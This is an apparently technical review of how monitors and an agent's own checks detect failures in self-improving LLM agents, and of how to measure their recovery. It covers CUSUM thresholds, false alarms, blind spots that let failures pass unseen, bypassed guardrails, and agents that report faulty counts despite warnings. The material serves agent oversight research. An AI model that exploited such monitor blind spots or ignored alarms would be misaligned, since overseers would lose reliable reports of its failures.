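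If an agent normally succeeds at 90% of its tasks and a fault lowers this to 50%, each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the sum and each success adds ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. With a threshold of 4, three failures in a row set off the alarm by raising the sum from 0 to 4.83. A failure, a success and two more failures also set it off, taking the sum through 1.61, 1.02 and 2.63 to 4.24.

Before the fault, the average change per task is 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.37, so the sum stays near zero. After the fault, it is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51. At that rate, the sum reaches the threshold of 4 in about eight tasks (4 ÷ 0.51). This estimate ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last failure carries the sum past the threshold.

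A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h observations on the average time to a false alarm when there is no fault. In the example, each observation is one task.

| Threshold h | Approximate delay after the fault | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 tasks | 7 tasks |
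| 4 | 8 tasks | 55 tasks |
| 6 | 12 tasks | 403 tasks |
| 8 | 16 tasks | 2,981 tasks |

Raising the threshold by 2 delays the alarm by about four tasks. Over those tasks, an agent with a 50% success rate would have 1.6 more failures than a healthy agent. The higher threshold also makes the guaranteed average time to a false alarm 7.4 times as long. This guarantee is cautious. At a threshold of 4, it is 55 tasks, while a direct calculation for this example gives an average of roughly 320. Even so, about one in four fault-free series of 100 tasks would contain a false alarm.

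The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports Gary Lorden's proof that, as false alarms become rare, no rule can do essentially better than CUSUM on worst-case delay. To detect the same fault sooner without more false alarms, the tester therefore needs more informative data, such as a check on every step instead of one result per task.

### When the test expects the wrong change

The weights in the example assume a drop to 50%. If the fault only lowers success to 80%, the average change in the sum is 0.2 × 1.61 − 0.8 × 0.59 = −0.15. The sum then tends to fall even though the agent is failing twice as often as before, and the alarm goes off only if failures happen to cluster. The sum tends to rise only when the success rate is below about 73%. Testers should choose the weights for the smallest drop they care about and accept that detection will take longer.

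In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in how self-improving agents manage their memories. ExpeL and ACE, two systems that save lessons from past work, keep a score for each lesson. A helpful use adds one point, a harmful use subtracts one, and the system drops or flags the lesson when its score gets too low. If the facts change and a lesson fails a quarter of the time, it still gains more points than it loses. The scores also have no upper limit, so a lesson with hundreds of successes has to fail hundreds of times before the system drops or flags it.

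Zhou and colleagues applied these rules to stored answer tables in long simulated streams of questions, editing the underlying facts along the way. Across five models, 156 stored memories became stale while in use. The ExpeL-style count left 50% of them in use at the end and the ACE-style count left 47%, compared with 2% for a CUSUM test with weights fitted to each memory. With delays capped at 10,000 uses, the average detection delay was 4,069 uses for the ExpeL-style count, 3,949 for the ACE-style count and 67 for CUSUM. They calculate that if a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, one failure should weigh as much as about seven successes.

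This evidence comes from memories that an agent keeps and reuses, but the conditions were favourable because an exact checker decided whether each sampled answer was right. In the real ExpeL and ACE, a language model casts the votes and can be wrong.

An alarm's settings become outdated as the agent improves. Suppose the agent in the example learns to succeed at 97% of its tasks, and a fault then lowers this to 80%. A test still set for a drop from 90% to 50% will usually miss this 17-point loss. The tester should re-estimate p₀ from fault-free runs of the agent as it was just before the fault.

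*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that a monitor can fail when its baseline is outdated. Dubey's monitor applies CUSUM to signals such as the content of each step and the tools called, with a threshold set from healthy runs. When a monitor calibrated on agents using Qwen2.5-7B was applied to agents using Llama-3.1-8B, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and could barely tell good runs from bad. It separated them well once it had a baseline from the new agents. None of these agents improved themselves, and swapping the whole model is a bigger change than most self-improving agents make, so a learned skill may degrade the baseline less.

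### Misses, false alarms and harmless changes

An average delay usually covers only the failures that the monitor detected. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured both the delay and the share of cases caught, using monitors that watch a language model's text for the point where it starts making things up. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens (word fragments) on average, the fastest monitor raised its alarm 11.5 tokens after that point but caught only 24% of cases. A simpler monitor took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%, so ranking by delay alone would favour the monitor that missed more.

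Itkin then counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, which raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Testers of agents can likewise give each miss a delay equal to the rest of the test. They should also publish the test's length, since a longer test increases the delay assigned to each miss.

One of Dubey's checks shows that fault detection in agents can also be fast but incomplete. It tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. The check flagged 218 faulted runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault's onset, and none of 1,825 healthy runs. But it caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted content, 44% of those with a repeating loop, and none of those with other injected faults. The checks that self-improving agents write for themselves can also have high miss rates.

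Monitors miss some failures because the run ends too soon. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs that Dubey examined, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's onset. A test that needs about eight observations to build up evidence cannot detect those failures, however well the tester chooses its weights. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, Dubey's main monitor detected 4.8% of the failures in this collection.

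A false alarm rate needs a stated unit. A rate of 1% per step sounds low, but if the steps are independent, a healthy run of 120 steps has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate per run is easier to interpret when runs have similar lengths. For a self-improving agent that works through many tasks, the average number of tasks between false alarms is usually more helpful.

False alarms need a separate count in runs with harmless changes, because a monitor that reacts to any change may raise none in unchanged runs. The closest figures come from SSCBench, which gave a language-model judge a description of what would count as counterevidence and asked whether the agent had relied on false information. The judge wrongly said yes in 5 of 32 clean runs (16%) and in 16 of 20 runs (80%) where the fault was present but the agent had not relied on it. An evaluation using only clean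 runs would have missed the higher error rate.

### How early failures show, and where

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what a monitor can find before, during and after a run. The agents were fixed rather than self-improving, and most of the failures arose naturally, so there was usually no injected fault from which to measure a delay. Before a run, only the agent's configuration exists, so the researchers asked whether it granted more permissions than the task needed. A language-model judge scored 0.695, somewhat better than the 0.601 from flagging every permission, on a scale that accounts for both missed and needless flags.

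In the second stage, detectors received the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each recorded run. The researchers measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing, and set a threshold of 0.70. On 376 coding runs, several detectors met the threshold with only the first quarter of the run, and the best reached 0.81. On 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench, no detector met it even with the whole run, and the best reached about 0.67.

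CatchBench calls the smallest share of a run that meets the threshold the "time to detection", but this does not measure when a detector would raise an alarm. The detectors only ranked runs, and nobody can tell that a run is 25% complete while it is still going. Failed coding runs were also shorter than successful ones, and the number of steps in the first quarter of a run reveals its total length. A detector that used only run size, with a suitably flexible formula, scored 0.79 at that point. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other raised the score by 0.005, which Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A fairer test would cut every run after the same number of steps and record when the first alarm came.

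Models often fail to identify the decisive step in a failed run, even when they have the complete record. In a test on 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 picked the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive in 45% of cases. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50%. A rule based only on a step's position in the run scored 16%.

The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* similarly tests the detection of injected faults. It uses recorded runs from five applications in which several fixed agents work together. The runs cover ten types of fault and include some without faults. A detector reads the record of a finished run and ranks the possible fault types. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, ranked the right type first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It named the right component in 31% of cases and got both the type and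 component right in 22%.

DeepSeek's accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault. Its top three answers included the right one in 24 of 25 runs with a failed tool and 23 of 25 with a timeout between agents, both of which leave an explicit error in the record. They included it in only 4 of 25 runs with corrupted tool output and 1 of 25 with a bypassed guardrail, where the safety check passes a request it should have blocked and the false approval looks the same in the record as a real one.

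The fault-free runs change how some of the other scores should be interpreted. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, listed an overloaded context among its top three answers in 8 of the 25 runs that had one, while DeepSeek did so in none. But Qwen3-1.7B also often gave that answer for runs without an overloaded context, and it recognised only 1 of 25 fault-free runs as normal, compared with 22 for DeepSeek.

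Some faults became much easier to identify when the detector also received a fault-free record of the same task. Qwen3-14B's top three guesses included the right fault type 55 percentage points more often for an overloaded context and 35 points more often for a slow tool. The extra record did not help with bypassed guardrails, and results for corrupted output got slightly worse. For a fixed agent, any earlier fault-free run of the task can be used for comparison. A self-improving agent may have changed since that run, and a detector could mistake newly learned behavior for a fault, so the fault-free record has to come from a copy with the same memory and code.

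## Whether self-improving agents notice failures they can repair

The monitors in the previous section mostly watched fixed agents from the outside. A self-improving agent can write its own checks and make its own repairs, but the ability to repair a fault is of little use if nothing alerts the agent to it. Cao and colleagues, who changed the Venmo default, measured detection and repair on the same failures. In four of five domains, the checks that Codex wrote into its programs missed at least half of the failures. The researchers tested repair in three of those four domains, and Codex fixed nearly all the failures its checks had missed.

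### Building the programs and changing their environments

Two of the five domains are Atari games. In Seaquest, the program steers a submarine that rescues divers, and in Kangaroo it has to complete levels. In service autoscaling, it adds and removes servers as traffic to a simulated cloud service changes. The other two domains are the AppWorld daily report and Craftax, a survival game in which the program gathers materials and makes tools. Codex wrote programs for all five domains. Six other models wrote programs for some of them, and all six covered service autoscaling.

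Each agent ran its program in the original environment, studied the failures and revised the program, its checks and its notes. In Kangaroo, service autoscaling and Craftax, this process ran for three generations of three parallel sessions, and each new generation started from the best version in the previous one. Seaquest and AppWorld used a single session, which lasted a median of 26 minutes for Seaquest and 6 minutes for AppWorld.

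In every domain, task performance alone determined which version survived, so a program with useless checks could survive. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory with a stricter rule. The system accepted an edit only if it improved success or made the runs more efficient, without harming behaviour that already worked. But that rule doesn't test whether the program would detect a change in its environment either.

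Some evidence suggests that self-improving agents are better at predicting gains than damage. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote the software around a coding agent, and each time predicted which benchmark tasks its edits would fix and which they would break. It correctly predicted 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the breakages. Random guessing would have caught about 11% of the fixes and 5% of the breakages.

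The checks in Cao and colleagues' study test assumptions that the program's rules rely on, such as how much oxygen an action uses. Outside AppWorld, an assumption counts as broken once it has been wrong at least three times in an episode (one run of a game or one simulated day) and wrong more often than right. In AppWorld, a single contradiction is enough. A broken assumption raises an alarm for the episode. Some program formats had no checks, and only 20 of the 40 Seaquest programs had any.

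The experimenters then froze each program and ran it for ten episodes in the original environment and ten under each change. Isolated Codex sessions wrote most of the changes. They had access to the environment's code and a description of the task, but not to the programs or their results. They wrote 12 changes for each domain except Seaquest, for which they wrote 16 and the developers had already written nine. One Seaquest change lets the submarine's torpedoes destroy divers, and one service autoscaling change makes new servers take fifteen minutes to boot instead of three.

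Each program that falls below half of its original performance under a change counts as one failure. The checks count as detecting a failure if they raise an alarm in at least five of the ten episodes.

The experimenters called the agent back after every failure and told it nothing about what had changed. The study's main measure is the share of failures that the program missed and the agent could repair:

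G = (1/N) × Σ (1 − Dᵢ) Rᵢ.

N is the number of failures. Dᵢ is 1 if the program's own checks detected failure i, and Rᵢ is 1 if the agent repaired it. Otherwise, each is 0. If the checks miss six of ten failures and the agent can repair five of those six, G is 0.5.

### What the checks missed

The table shows the results for the Codex programs that had checks, with two other detectors for comparison.

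| Domain | Programs | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 20 | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 6 | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 4 | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 4 | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 3 | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The one-line outcome rule raises an alarm when an episode's success count, such as the number of rescues, is below half the average of 20 normal runs. It's unsurprising that this works, since failure is defined by nearly the same threshold. But the rule needs a success count that the program can read while it runs, and an AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct.

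The general monitor uses 20 normal runs to learn the usual range of many simple statistics, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears within 500 steps. It raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. It detects most failures in the two Atari games and service autoscaling, but it responds to any change, including harmless ones. It raised alarms on 73% of the harmless changes in Seaquest, 64% in Kangaroo, 51% in service autoscaling, 37% in AppWorld and 100% in Craftax. The outcome rule raised alarms on 11% of the harmless changes in Seaquest, 7% in Craftax and none in Kangaroo or service autoscaling.

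The programs' own checks in Seaquest also raised false alarms, in 21% of unchanged episodes. When the experimenters recalculated the alarms so that a single contradiction was always enough to trigger one, misses fell to 11%, but false alarms rose to 79% of unchanged episodes.

The checks in service autoscaling improved with each generation of Codex programs but still missed most failures. They missed 95% in the first generation, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. Selection for performance may therefore improve detection as a side effect.

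Codex detected failures much better when detection was the task. After the learning session, it was asked to write a separate monitor for its Seaquest program. These monitors missed 25% of all 295 failures, including those of programs without checks, and raised alarms on only 8% of harmless changes and about 1% of unchanged episodes. Codex also reviewed unlabelled recordings of Seaquest episodes, and it identified all 120 from failing changes as changed and none of the 80 unchanged ones. The three open models tested on AppWorld recordings recognised only 62%, 50% and 10% of their failing days.

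### What the agents could repair

The repair test in Seaquest used a second set of changes, which caused 107 failures. The program raised no alarm in 77 of these, and Codex repaired 69 of the 77. Codex also repaired all 37 unreported failures in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. G is therefore 64% in Seaquest, 80% in service autoscaling and 95% in AppWorld.

These shares include programs that had no checks and so could never raise an alarm. They account for 46 of the 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, 21 of the 37 in service autoscaling and 30 of the 55 in AppWorld. Among programs with checks, the share both missed and repaired is still 16 of 25 in service autoscaling and 25 of 28 in AppWorld. G fairly measures how much repair ability goes unused, but the miss rates in the table are better evidence about the checks.

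Under the changes, the Seaquest programs averaged 5% of their original performance before repair and 81% after. Giving Codex a detailed report from the monitor instead of a bare alert changed performance after repair by no more than about one percentage point.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that such information mattered a great deal. The study tested whether a model could repair out-of-date skills, which are stored written procedures. The model repaired 10% of them in one round when told only that a skill was stale, and 78% when told which assumption had failed. Codex's result probably differs because Codex could investigate the changed environment during its session, while a model editing a document in one round cannot find out a new version number or address.

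Repairing AppWorld programs for one change did not prepare them for others. The repaired programs got 48% of days right under the other changes, compared with 47% before the repair. Repairs can also damage what already worked. In the original environment, the repaired program performed less than half as well as before in 14 of 64 AppWorld sessions with Qwen3.8-27B, 13 of 61 with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 13 of 56 with gemma-4-31B, but in only one of 58 with Codex. A test of a self-improving agent should therefore run the repaired program in both the original and changed environments.

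### Why a correct check can raise no alarm

One Seaquest program has a rule for picking up divers. A check on the rule tests whether the number of divers on board goes up when the submarine touches a diver. The check is correct, but it gives a result only when the submarine touches the diver it is chasing.

One change makes divers swim away from the submarine when it comes near. The submarine keeps chasing them but never touches one, so the check that depends on contact never gives a result. Steering, firing and oxygen all work as before, so the other checks pass. The program had averaged 3.6 rescues per episode and now makes none, yet its checks raise no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The general monitor raises one in all ten because the number of divers on board no longer changes at its usual rate.

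A standard result in statistics explains why a better alarm rule cannot help here. Let z be the information that a detector uses, with distribution P₀ in healthy runs and P₁ in failing ones. Then

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If z records only how often the pickup check fails, a run with evasive divers looks the same as a healthy one. The distance is then close to zero, so the detector can hardly do better than raise alarms at random. If z also records how often the check passes, the two kinds of run look very different, since that count drops to zero.

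Cao and colleagues tested this on the Seaquest programs with checks. They used the 20 normal runs to learn how often each check usually fails, and raised an alarm when the count left its usual range. This missed 61% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged episodes. When they also counted how often each check passes, they missed 15% of failures, and false alarms rose only to 4%. They had chosen these settings on the same data. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11% to 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs, and 48% for the six other models in service autoscaling.

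Another experiment added statistics from the general monitor to each program's checks and left the program otherwise unchanged. Adding statistics known to respond to the change in question cut the misses from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in service autoscaling (with programs from all seven models) and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics made almost no difference. Adding 32 statistics chosen at random, which requires no advance knowledge of the change, reduced the misses to 4%, 4% and 15%, respectively. The programs' records therefore contained signs of most failures, but the original checks did not examine those signs.

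Studies of fixed agents suggest the same. Dubey tested a simple check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. This check caught 60% of failures alone and 96% when combined with a second check that the agent had made every required call, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The second check, like the count of passed checks in Seaquest, detects when something that should have happened did not.

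*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from teams of fixed agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

### Telling the agent what its checks are for

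The standard Seaquest instructions told Codex to write a check for everything its rules relied on. They didn't mention that the program would later run alone, or that an alarm would bring Codex back to repair it. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining both points and compared 16 new programs written with it to 16 written without it.

The informed programs missed 6% of 84 failures, compared with 69% of 90 for the standard programs. Alarms rose from 6% to 10% in unchanged episodes and from 11% to 12% on harmless changes. All 16 informed programs had at least one check that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and none of the standard programs did. Such a check would catch the evasive divers because it detects missing rescues whatever the reason. Without these progress checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of their failures, so their other checks were no better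 than those in the standard programs.

In AppWorld, a program cannot observe whether it succeeded. With a similar paragraph, Codex's programs missed none of 122 failures, compared with 95% of 112 without it. The informed programs instead compared different ways of getting the same information, such as checking that a filtered request returned the same items as filtering the complete list themselves. They raised no alarms on unchanged days, but did so on 9% of harmless changes. They were also about three times as long as the standard programs, and their reports were correct on 96% of unchanged days, compared with 100% for the standard programs.

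*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) used the same kind of comparison with fixed agents. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many samples are both human and frozen. That number plus the number of human samples that are not frozen must equal the total number of human samples. If the catalogue ignores the second condition, the sum is wrong. When the software around the agent ran this test and withheld any count that failed it, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. When it only attached a warning, 70.1% were still wrong, because the agents usually reported the count anyway. So detecting a fault is not enough if the agent can ignore the alarm. In Cao and colleagues' deployments, an alarm automatically starts a repair session.

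The added paragraph helped the open models little or not at all. In AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B's miss rate fell from 94% to 84%, but gemma-4-31B's rose from 86% to 100% and Mistral-Medium-3.5's from 51% to 87%. Mistral's 51% was misleading because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day.

Knowing the purpose of the checks may not fully explain Codex's improvement. The paragraph also included a warning that the environment could change, with general examples such as an action losing its usual effect or an API returning different responses. It also included instructions to write assumptions that would break whenever the program could no longer do its job, whatever the cause. A further test could give some agents only the purpose and others only the warning. So far, the results show that Codex can write good checks when it has clear instructions, but that it did not do so with the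 standard instructions.

More detailed requests did not always help. When the experimenters asked for separate Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, Codex's monitors missed no failures, but they raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. In another group, Codex could test its checks on five sample changes while writing its programs. Those programs missed 17% of failures, no improvement on the 6% missed with the paragraph alone.

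### What a missed failure costs over ten days

Cao and colleagues estimated the cost of missed failures by combining recorded episodes into ten-day deployments in which the environment changes just before day 4. On the first day with an alarm, the agent gets one repair session, and the repaired program runs from the next day. The value of a deployment is

V = total task success over the ten days ÷ total success of the original program with no change.

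The three days before the change contribute 0.3 to this value even if the program then fails completely. If an alarm on day 4 leads to a full repair, days 5 to 10 contribute another 0.6, for a total of 0.9. The table gives the average value for failing deployments of Codex programs with checks.

| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
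| Separate monitor that Codex wrote on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing the program's own checks with the general monitor added 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in service autoscaling. Keeping the old checks and replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, one that always restores the original performance, added only 0.01 and 0.03. The gains were small because Codex's repairs were already good and even a perfect repairer can act only after an alarm.

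Part of the Seaquest gain comes from the one-session limit. In 24 of the 61 failing deployments, the program's own checks raised a false alarm before the change and used up the session. They called Codex after the change in 15 and never called it in the other 22. If early alarms did not use up the session, the program's own checks would reach a value of 0.60, and the general monitor's advantage would shrink from 0.35 to 0.21, which is still large. A tester who reuses this design should report results both with and without early alarms counting toward the limit.

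Better detection helps much less when the agent is bad at repairs. In service autoscaling, the value was 0.38 without any call. The general monitor raised it to only 0.46 for programs by Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 0.47 for programs by gemma-4-31B. With the same monitor, a perfect repairer would have added another 0.44 and 0.41, respectively. Testers have to vary detection and repair separately to find out which ability limits an agent.

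These deployments all contained a failure, which favours a monitor that raises many alarms. For service autoscaling, the experimenters also had repair sessions for harmless changes, so they could count both kinds of change. Over all 48 changed deployments, the value was 0.74 with the old checks and 0.89 with the general monitor, which called Codex twice as often (83% of deployments compared with 42%). Subtracting the value of one day of normal work for each session lowers these values to 0.70 and 0.81. The general monitor stays ahead until the deduction reaches 3.7 days per session. When the program still works after the change, however, its calls are a net loss with a deduction of one day each.

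A simple trigger can work well. A rule that called the agent when a day's success fell below half the level of the preceding days reached 0.82 in both domains. GLM-5.2, a language model that read daily summaries of the cloud service, reached only 0.55. In 57% of failing deployments, it called the agent before anything had changed.

In AppWorld, where no such rule is possible, the standard programs had a value of 0.36 with their own checks, hardly better than their 0.33 with no calls. With the added paragraph, the informed programs reached 0.90, the same as with a call on the day of the change.

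### How far the results can be trusted

Outside Seaquest, the miss rates for Codex come from three to six programs per domain. Cao and colleagues therefore also pooled all the standard programs with checks from every model, and calculated intervals that allow for the small numbers of both programs and changes. Under the blind changes, the checks missed 63% of failures in Seaquest (95% interval 40% to 83%), 50% in Kangaroo (8% to 100%), 64% in service autoscaling (44% to 83%) and 84% in AppWorld (73% to 93%). Only the AppWorld interval rules out a true rate below one half, and the Kangaroo interval is too wide to tell us much.

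The failures also came mostly from a few changes. Five of the 25 changes in the first Seaquest set caused 187 of the 295 failures, and three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in the repair test. The finding that Codex repairs most Seaquest failures therefore applies mainly to those three changes.

The definition of failure in AppWorld changed during the study. Under the original definition, a program failed if the number of correct fields in the report fell by half, and none did. Under the second, a day succeeded only if the whole report was correct, and a change counted only if some program could still get a day right. This left 18 failures, below the minimum of 20 the experimenters had set. The 89% in the table comes from a third version that counted all 12 changes. Choosing a definition this late would normally make the result weak evidence. However, the experimenters then registered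 the third version before testing 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures. This largely resolves the concern about the late change, although the new test used the same 12 changes.

The general monitor had the advantage of 20 normal runs that the programs' own checks did not have. The experimenters had also developed it on Seaquest, where its first two versions missed 42% and 20% of failures. The extra runs don't explain the whole gap, though. Even when the experimenters used the same runs to set the old checks' alarm limits, those checks missed 61% of Seaquest failures, while the informed checks missed only 6% without using those runs.

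Cao and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance and published every outcome. Of 120 predictions, 70 held, 36 failed and 14 remained undecided, often because there were too few failures or because sessions were lost. Many of the failed predictions were about how well the general monitor would work, but others were about the main question. The experimenters wrongly expected Codex's checks to keep missing at least 30% of Seaquest failures and half of AppWorld failures after the added paragraph. They also expected the checks in Craftax to miss at least 30% of failures, but the checks missed 10% in the first version of that test and none in the second, which is the one in the table. The evidence for missed failures is strong for programs written under the standard instructions in some domains, but it does not show that self-improving agents are generally unable to detect their own failures.

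The study also leaves out much of what a self-improving agent does after deployment. Each program was frozen until its single repair session, so the results cannot show whether an agent learns to write better checks after many faults. The experimenters also did not try an improvement loop that selects programs partly for how well they detect failures. They could test one with the same method by adding a few changed environments to each validation round and keeping others back for the final test.

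## Measuring recovery and lost performance

In their ten-day replays, Cao and colleagues combined detection and repair into a single value, total success over the period. A short, complete outage and a small, permanent decline can produce the same value. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure how long recovery takes and how much performance the agent loses. Both measurements depend on choices the tester should make before the first run.

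### When an agent counts as recovered

Whether an agent counts as recovered can depend on the threshold. Suppose an agent normally succeeds at 80% of its tasks. A fault lowers this to 40% for five periods, after which the agent holds steady at 76%. It counts as recovered after five periods if the threshold is 75%, but never does if the threshold is 78%. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the success rates can therefore get either result.

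Research on software that processes continuous streams of data offers a precedent for measuring recovery. *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Analysis of Fault Recovery in Stream Processing Frameworks* (2024) describes experiments that killed parts of running systems every five minutes. A system counted as recovered when its throughput returned to within 15% of normal and stayed there for at least 40 seconds. The follow-up, *High-level Stream Processing* (2024), kept the 15% threshold but required at least 160 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth for such values, so there is good reason to publish the ones used.

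An agent's recovery is harder to recognise because each task may yield only a success or a failure. Suppose a healthy agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and a broken one at 40%, and the tester defines recovery as at least seven successes in a window of ten consecutive tasks. The healthy agent meets this standard in 88% of windows and the broken one in 5%. If the standard is at least 14 successes in 20 tasks, the figures are 91% and 0.6%. The longer window is safer, especially if the tester checks a new window after every task, which gives a broken agent many chances to pass by luck.

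Recovery time ends when the successful window begins, but the tester can confirm the recovery only once the window is complete. The test must therefore run for a full window after the latest recovery it is meant to record.

One recovery may also be a poor guide to the next. In the stream-processing experiments, Kafka Streams coped well with the sixth failure in a series but took about four minutes to recover from the seventh. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery should state the configuration, the workload, the timing of the fault and the state left behind by earlier recoveries. With a self-improving agent, the tester should report results for the first, second and later faults separately, because the agent may have learned a fix from earlier faults or accumulated workarounds that interfere with recovery.

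### Detecting, deciding and acting

Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapted the engineer's "mean time to recovery" to systems of several agents. He divides each recovery into three parts:

recovery time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

In the ten-day Venmo example, detection took two of the three days, so even an instant repair would have saved only one.

In 200 simulated runs, Or tested the measure. Each time, a program retrieved news articles for a query and calculated how similar the best match was to the query. A similarity below 0.6 counted as a fault, and random disturbances could also cause one. The program then chose one of four recovery actions at random, with fixed weights, and applied simulated delays for deciding and acting.

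The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds. The medians by action were 4.46 seconds for retrying a tool, 5.94 for making a new plan, 6.99 for rolling back to an earlier state and 12.22 for asking a human. Carrying out the action took most of the time. But the simulation set these delays, and every run recovered, so the numbers illustrate how to record recovery time and are not evidence of how fast real agents recover.

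The paper also has two problems that a tester should avoid. First, its formal definition measures recovery time from when the system detects the fault, but the sum above includes detection time. An agent that took an hour to notice a fault and six seconds to fix it would have a recovery time of six seconds by the definition and just over an hour by the sum. Second, the paper describes a summary ratio, 1 − (recovery time ÷ time between faults) = 0.077, as meaning that about 8% of running time was spent on repair. By the paper's own uptime formula, however, the system worked normally for 6.73 ÷ (6.73 + 6.21), or 52% of the time, so repair took nearly half.

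Timing a decision to restart doesn't show whether the decision was good. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the effect of restarting failed runs from an earlier step. Restarting at the best point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. When a language model chose the point, expected success fell by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the model. The models often restarted too late or not at all, and the newest ones would also have restarted eight out of ten runs that were going to succeed.

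### Seconds, model calls or tasks

Clock time matters to users, but it also depends on the computer. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran the same agent software against the same faults on two machines. Median recovery took 1.09 seconds on the Windows machine and 0.28 seconds on the Linux one.

Counting model calls removes most of this dependence. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a ReAct agent needs three to five calls, or about 1 to 2.5 seconds, to replace a failed tool, and about eight calls when three tools fail together. However, call counts leave out waiting time, since an agent may make no calls while it pauses overnight for a person's approval.

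For a self-improving agent that works through a long series of tasks, the number of tasks until recovery is usually the best main measure because it shows how much of the agent's work the fault affected. But this count is too coarse when the agent recovers within a single task, and tasks can differ greatly in length, so testers should also report the number of model calls and the time until recovery.

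Testers also need to set the deadline carefully. Iannillo and colleagues stopped each run after 3,000 seconds or a fixed number of rounds, 40 in two of their frameworks and 25 in the third. They counted runs that hit either limit as failures rather than excluding them.

### Runs that never recover

Some agents finish the task with steps missing and never notice. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* calls the recovery time in such cases "effectively infinite". Including these runs would make the average recovery time infinite, but averaging only the runs that recovered can make a poor agent look fast.

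Suppose two agents each face ten faults, with a deadline of 20 tasks. Agent X recovers from nine of them, after six tasks each time. Agent Y recovers from three, after two tasks each time.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, recovered runs only | 6 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Share recovered by the deadline | 90% | 30% |
| Mean time, cut off at the deadline | 7.4 tasks | 14.6 tasks |

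Agent Y appears three times as fast on the first measure because that measure leaves out its seven worst runs. The last measure counts each of those runs as 20 tasks, so Agent Y's mean is (3 × 2 + 7 × 20) ÷ 10 = 14.6 tasks.

The share of faults recovered from by a deadline is the easiest figure to explain, and a tester can report it for more than one deadline. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the failed actions of GPT-6 Astra as it controlled robots. The model recovered from 38.9% of them within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. These were the model's own mistakes, not injected faults. A mistake near the end of an episode left less time for recovery, so the 57.7% figure depends partly on when the mistakes happened.

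A survival curve gives the same information for every possible deadline. It plots S(t), the share of runs that have not recovered by time t. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all recovery times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of runs that recover at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still unrecovered and under observation just before it. For Agent Y, the curve stays at 1 until two tasks have passed, then drops to 0.7 and remains there. The area under the curve up to the deadline is the cut-off mean, here 2 × 1 + 18 × 0.7 = 14.6 tasks. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both the curve and the area to study when agents end an episode of up to 20 steps, though without injecting faults.

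The formula can also use runs that stopped before the deadline, but only if they stopped for a reason unrelated to the agent's chance of recovery, such as a power cut in the laboratory. If the agent crashed or used up its budget because of the fault, the tester should count it as unrecovered until the deadline.

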